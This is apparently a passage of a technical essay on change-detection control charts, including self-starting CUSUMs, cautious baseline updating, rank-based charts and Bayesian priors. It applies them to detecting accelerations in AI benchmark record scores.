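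They compare this with the ordinary two-sample $t$-test. If one sample's mean stayed the same in every repetition, the test's false-positive rate would differ from the stated 5%, but nobody considers that a defect. In their view, the self-starting CUSUM completely solves the estimation problem, at least for normal data.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which repetitions matter. For AI progress, Lombard and Hawkins's argument is persuasive up to the first alarm. There is only one history, but most $t$-tests also use data that were collected only once. An observer who starts a chart with $h = 2.84$ has an 18% chance of a false alarm within 20 points, averaged over all the histories that might have occurred. The observer can't tell whether the warm-up happened to run high or low, so 18% is a reasonable estimate of the risk.

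The position of Keefe and colleagues becomes more relevant after an alarm. Collecting new warm-up data would mean discarding the old records and waiting for eight new ones, which takes almost 14 months at seven records a year. The chart can't raise an alarm during that time. Most observers would probably keep the old records, and any error in them would carry over into the next run.

The guarantee also requires that the start of the warm-up not depend on the scores. An analyst who begins a series where scores seemed to jump is likely to begin with an unusually high score. This high first score tilts the first fitted lines downwards, so later predictions are too low and false alarms become more common.

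### How the chart absorbs a change

Suppose the level rises by $d$ after $m$ clean points. When the $n$-th new point arrives, the baseline contains $m+n-1$ points, of which $n-1$ already have the higher level. Their average is therefore too high by $d(n-1)/(m+n-1)$, and the expected deviation of the new point is

$$d\,\frac{m}{m+n-1}.$$

With eight clean points, the deviation has halved by the ninth new point. An error in the warm-up mean fades at the same rate. A warm-up mean that is too low by $d$ has the same effect on the chart as a real rise of $d$ at the start of monitoring, so a chart that dilutes the error also absorbs the rise.

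A self-starting chart therefore has limited time to detect a level shift. With eight clean points and a shift of one standard deviation, the expected recursive residual is 0.94 at the first new point and falls below 0.5 at the ninth. Until then, each expected residual exceeds the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, but the total excess is only about 1.5, so the sum reaches 2.84 only if noise adds the rest. If that doesn't happen soon, the chart may never raise an alarm, except a later false one. Estimating the noise makes detection even harder, because the shifted points also inflate $s$.

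Some of this loss comes from the short baseline rather than from the self-starting method. If the analyst knew the date of the change and simply compared the mean of the $m$ old points with the mean of $N$ new ones, the expected difference would be

$$d\sqrt{\frac{mN}{m+N}}$$

standard errors. This never exceeds $d\sqrt m$ (with $d$ in standard deviations), or 2.8 for the example above, however much new data arrive. The recursive residuals contain exactly the same amount of evidence, but a plain CUSUM doesn't use it efficiently, because it deducts the same allowance from strong early residuals and weak later ones.

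In *Model based control charts in stage 1 quality control*, Koning gives a formula for the expected value of each recursive residual under any pattern of change, and weights each residual in proportion to that value. These weights make the best use of the evidence if the analyst has specified the right pattern. Koning reports that a chart weighted for a linear trend also detects sudden shifts well if they don't come too early in the data.

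The formula also covers a steady drift away from a level baseline. The running mean then lags behind the data, and the expected deviation keeps growing at about half the rate of the drift. A chart that assumes a level baseline therefore absorbs only part of a new slope, while one that refits a line absorbs all of it.

Suppose the slope rises by $g$ per point after $m$ equally spaced clean points. The $n$-th new point is $ng$ above the old line, but the refitted line has moved up as well. Working through the least-squares weights gives the expected gap

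$$g\,\frac{n\,m(m-1)}{(m+n-1)(m+n-2)}.$$

The table shows both kinds of change for a baseline of eight clean points.

| New point | Level shift: gap from the updated mean | Slope change: distance from the old line | Slope change: gap from the refitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 $d$ | 1 $g$ | 1.00 $g$ |
| 2nd | 0.89 $d$ | 2 $g$ | 1.56 $g$ |
| 4th | 0.73 $d$ | 4 $g$ | 2.04 $g$ |
| 6th | 0.62 $d$ | 6 $g$ | 2.15 $g$ |
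| 9th | 0.50 $d$ | 9 $g$ | 2.10 $g$ |
| 16th | 0.35 $d$ | 16 $g$ | 1.77 $g$ |

The gap for a slope change grows at first, peaks when monitoring has lasted nearly as long as the baseline, and then shrinks, even though the series keeps moving away from its old trend. After division by the square root, the expected recursive residual is at most about 1.9 times $g$. If $g$ is below 0.27 standard deviations per point, the residual's expected value always stays under the allowance of 0.5.

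For a series like the current ECI line, with seven records a year and a scatter of 1.2 points, that threshold is an acceleration from 14 to about 16 points a year. Without noise, an acceleration to 18 points a year would take the CUSUM past 2.84 at the ninth new record, about 15 months after the change. If the old line were known perfectly, the CUSUM would pass 2.84 at the fourth new record, after about seven months.

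### The ECI records again

The plug-in CUSUM based on the six ECI records before April 2024 raised an alarm at GPT-5, but a self-starting CUSUM begun from the same records gave a different result. The table shows five of the next eleven records.

| Record | Plug-in value | Plug-in CUSUM | Self-starting value | Self-starting CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.33 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| o1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
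| o3 | 1.28 | 1.57 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5 | 1.37 | 3.35 (alarm) | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.65 | 5.14 | 0.82 | 2.59 |

The self-starting values are positive for nine records in a row, but the sum never reaches 2.84. By the end, the fitted slope has risen from 9.0 to 10.9 points a year. The lack of an alarm is reasonable because the six records give little information about the old pace. It is still a missed detection if progress accelerated in 2024, as later data suggest.

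By a rough calculation, if a self-starting CUSUM used the 13 records since September 2024 as its warm-up, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would together take it past 2.84, even after the line had shifted to include the first of the two. The calculation treats the scores as exact and the records as independent, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### Updating the baseline when the chart stays quiet

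A simpler approach is to keep an ordinary plug-in chart and add each new point to its baseline unless the point raises an alarm. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 charts of each type for each of 16 versions of this procedure. The charts had a target ARL of 370 and used samples of five measurements.

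The table shows the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the conditional ARL for charts that began with five baseline samples. Every row except the first gives the range after 1,995 more samples. In the third and fourth rows, each in-control sample had a 1% chance of starting a shift of half a standard deviation, which lasted until the next alarm. In the last row, the chance was 10% and the shift was three standard deviations.

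| Data during updating | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 33 to 1,897 | 5 to 264 | 5 to 235 |
| No changes | 335 to 408 | 298 to 389 | 291 to 390 |
| Small shifts, user can't trace them | 51 to 270 | 89 to 306 | 40 to 279 |
| Small shifts, user traces and removes them | 324 to 419 | 294 to 389 | 289 to 391 |
| Large shifts, user can't trace them | 333 to 410 | 81 to 295 | 10 to 40 |

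Updating the baseline with unshifted samples made the charts about as reliable as charts that had started with 2,000 samples. Shifted samples that entered the baseline did lasting damage. Small shifts harmed all three charts. Large shifts harmed the CUSUM and the EWMA because these charts often need more than one sample to raise an alarm, and by then the first shifted samples are already in the baseline. The Shewhart chart caught nearly all the large shifts immediately. Huberts and colleagues recommend updating the baseline if the user can find the cause of an alarm and trace when the change began.

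This condition is hard to meet for AI trends. A factory engineer can inspect a worn tool, but an observer of benchmark scores has only occasional clues, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. The benefits also come slowly, since 1,995 updates would take 285 years at seven records a year.

### Waiting before an update

Capizzi and Masarotto, in *Guaranteed In-Control Control Chart Performance with Cautious Parameter Learning* (2020), delay each update until the recent data look stable. They report that this reduces the variation in in-control ARLs and detects changes considerably better than wider limits alone. The rule adds up the squared standardised deviations since the last update. If there have been $r$ new points, the chart updates only when

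$$\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(\frac{x_j-\bar x}{s}\right)^2 < A\,r - B,$$

where $\bar x$ and $s$ come from the last update. They suggest $A = 1.5$ and $B = 50$.

When the baseline is good and the process is in control, each squared deviation averages 1. The left side then grows by about 1 per point and the right side by 1.5, so an update takes about 100 points. After a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, the left side grows by $1+\delta^2$ per point. A shift of more than about 0.7 standard deviations therefore tends to block the update, while a smaller one only delays it.

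The limits are still wider than they would be for a known baseline. For a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and a target ARL of 500, the basic limit is 5.07. The tables in Capizzi and Masarotto's supplement add 2.9 to that limit if the baseline has 50 points, and 0.44 if it has 500.

Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, found that the suggested settings often let data from small shifts into the baseline. With 50 baseline points, a target ARL of 370 and a shift of half a standard deviation, more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated their baseline before raising an alarm.

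Updating with shifted data can still help if the original baseline was poor. One of their simulations added 115 points, shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, to a baseline of 50 clean ones. The new limits were more accurate on average because the extra data reduced the random error by more than the shift biased the mean. The multiplier needed for the guarantee also fell from 3.61 standard deviations to 3.26. With 500 or more baseline points, updating often made detection worse, and they advise users to consider whether updating is still necessary.

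Huberts and colleagues therefore propose adjusting $A$ and $B$ to the baseline size $m$ and the smallest important shift $\delta$. For shifts above one standard deviation, they suggest $A = 2$ and $B = 50$. For smaller shifts and a Shewhart chart, $B$ is $(m+50)\delta$, and $A$ is $2 - \delta/2 - (m-50)/250$, rounded up, with a minimum of zero. They tested the rules on the torque of bolts in truck engines, using 102 measurements for the baseline and 238 more for monitoring. With the original settings, the chart never updated and raised the alarm at measurement 255. With the new settings, it updated several times and raised the alarm more than two batches of 17 measurements earlier. This is only one data set, and they caution that the rules may not apply to other designs.

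None of these settings suits a baseline of eight points. Huberts and colleagues show that estimation error raises the average squared deviation in control to

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(1+\frac1m\right).$$

The average is 1.06 for 50 points but 1.58 for eight, which is above $A = 1.5$. With eight points, the left side of the rule would therefore grow faster than the right on average, and most charts would be slow to update even if nothing had changed. With 13 points the average is 1.29, and the expected wait is about 240 points, or 34 years of ECI records.

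*Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) proposes a more gradual rule. Each new point has some probability of entering the baseline, and that probability falls when there are signs of a change. In simulations, this rule detected small and early shifts better than updating the baseline with every point, and detected larger or later shifts about as well. Early shifts are the hardest for a self-starting chart to detect because the baseline has the fewest pre-shift points, so any shifted points that enter it distort it more.

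### Charts based on ranks

Self-starting limits are exact only if the noise is normal, but a chart based on ranks doesn't need that assumption. If all orderings of the data are equally likely, the ninth point has a one-in-nine chance of being the highest so far, whatever the shape of the distribution. Each point's rank among the points so far is also independent of the earlier points' ranks. A CUSUM of suitably scaled ranks therefore needs no estimate of the mean or standard deviation, and every user can use the same limits.

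*Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017), by Lombard and Van Zyl, describes charts that rank the size of each deviation from a specified median and attach its sign. One version converts the signed ranks to roughly normal values. It doesn't require a known noise level, and the paper finds it no worse in any important respect than a normal CUSUM that does. For an ARL of 500, the two have similar limits, 2.2 and 2.323.

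This method still requires the user to know the median, which for an AI trend is the trend line. Ranking each score among all earlier scores removes that requirement but works only for a level baseline. In a list of record scores, every new score ranks first, so its rank carries no information. An analyst could instead rank the deviations from a fitted line, but errors in the slope would affect the ranks.

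Ranks also discard the size of a jump. If the ninth point is the highest so far, it gets the same rank whether it is one standard deviation above the others or ten. With normal scores and $k = 0.5$, the highest possible rank at point 9 adds only about 0.8 to a CUSUM. However large the jump after eight baseline points, the sum takes at least four new points to pass 2.84.

### Adding outside information

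The remaining option is to use information from outside the baseline, which in factories often means data from similar products. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) lists this alongside self-starting charts as a remedy for too little baseline data.

Bayesian charts have a formal method for learning a baseline during monitoring. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the mean and the noise, updates it with each observation, and uses the result to predict the next one. *Predictive Control Charts (PCC)*, by Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis, uses a "power prior", which gives historical data a weight between zero and one. At a weight of one half, 20 historical observations count roughly as ten. The historical data helps the chart estimate its baseline when a series is short.

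Their chart tests each new point against its predictive distribution, which suits isolated jumps. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes a related chart for lasting shifts, the Predictive Ratio CUSUM. It compares how likely each new point is under two predictions, one with no change and one with a shift of a chosen size, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total. The paper also cites 2026 work by Wang and colleagues on Bayesian CUSUMs with guaranteed in-control performance.

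A good prior can narrow the chart's limits substantially. Suppose an observer fits a line to eight reasoning records, which leaves six degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. A separate line fitted to the ten earlier non-reasoning records leaves eight, which count as four at half weight and bring the total to ten. If the two groups have the same scatter, the $t$-based limit at the first new point falls from 6.2 to 5.0 estimated standard deviations from the line.

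In the same example, the six ECI records up to Claude 3 Opus scatter around their line by 5.2 points, compared with 1.2 for the reasoning records. An observer who used those six records at half weight would estimate the noise at about 2.8 points, more than twice the scatter of the reasoning records. The limits would be much too wide, and the chart would miss changes it should detect.

A wrong prior for the slope does more damage as monitoring continues. With eight ECI-like records and a prior that influences the slope as much as the data do, a prior slope that is 2.6 points a year too low makes the combined estimate 1.3 points a year too low on average. By the eighth new record, the line is about two points below the true trend. The chart's limits are also narrower than the data alone would justify, because they are calculated as if the prior were sound. Even with the noise known exactly,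 the false-alarm rate at that record is about 1.1% instead of 0.27%. If the prior slope were too high by the same amount, the chart would tend to miss an acceleration.

Observers of AI progress disagree about the underlying pace, so they are likely to choose different priors. Eight or 13 records are too few to outweigh a confident prior quickly, so the same scores could set off an alarm on one observer's chart but not on another's.
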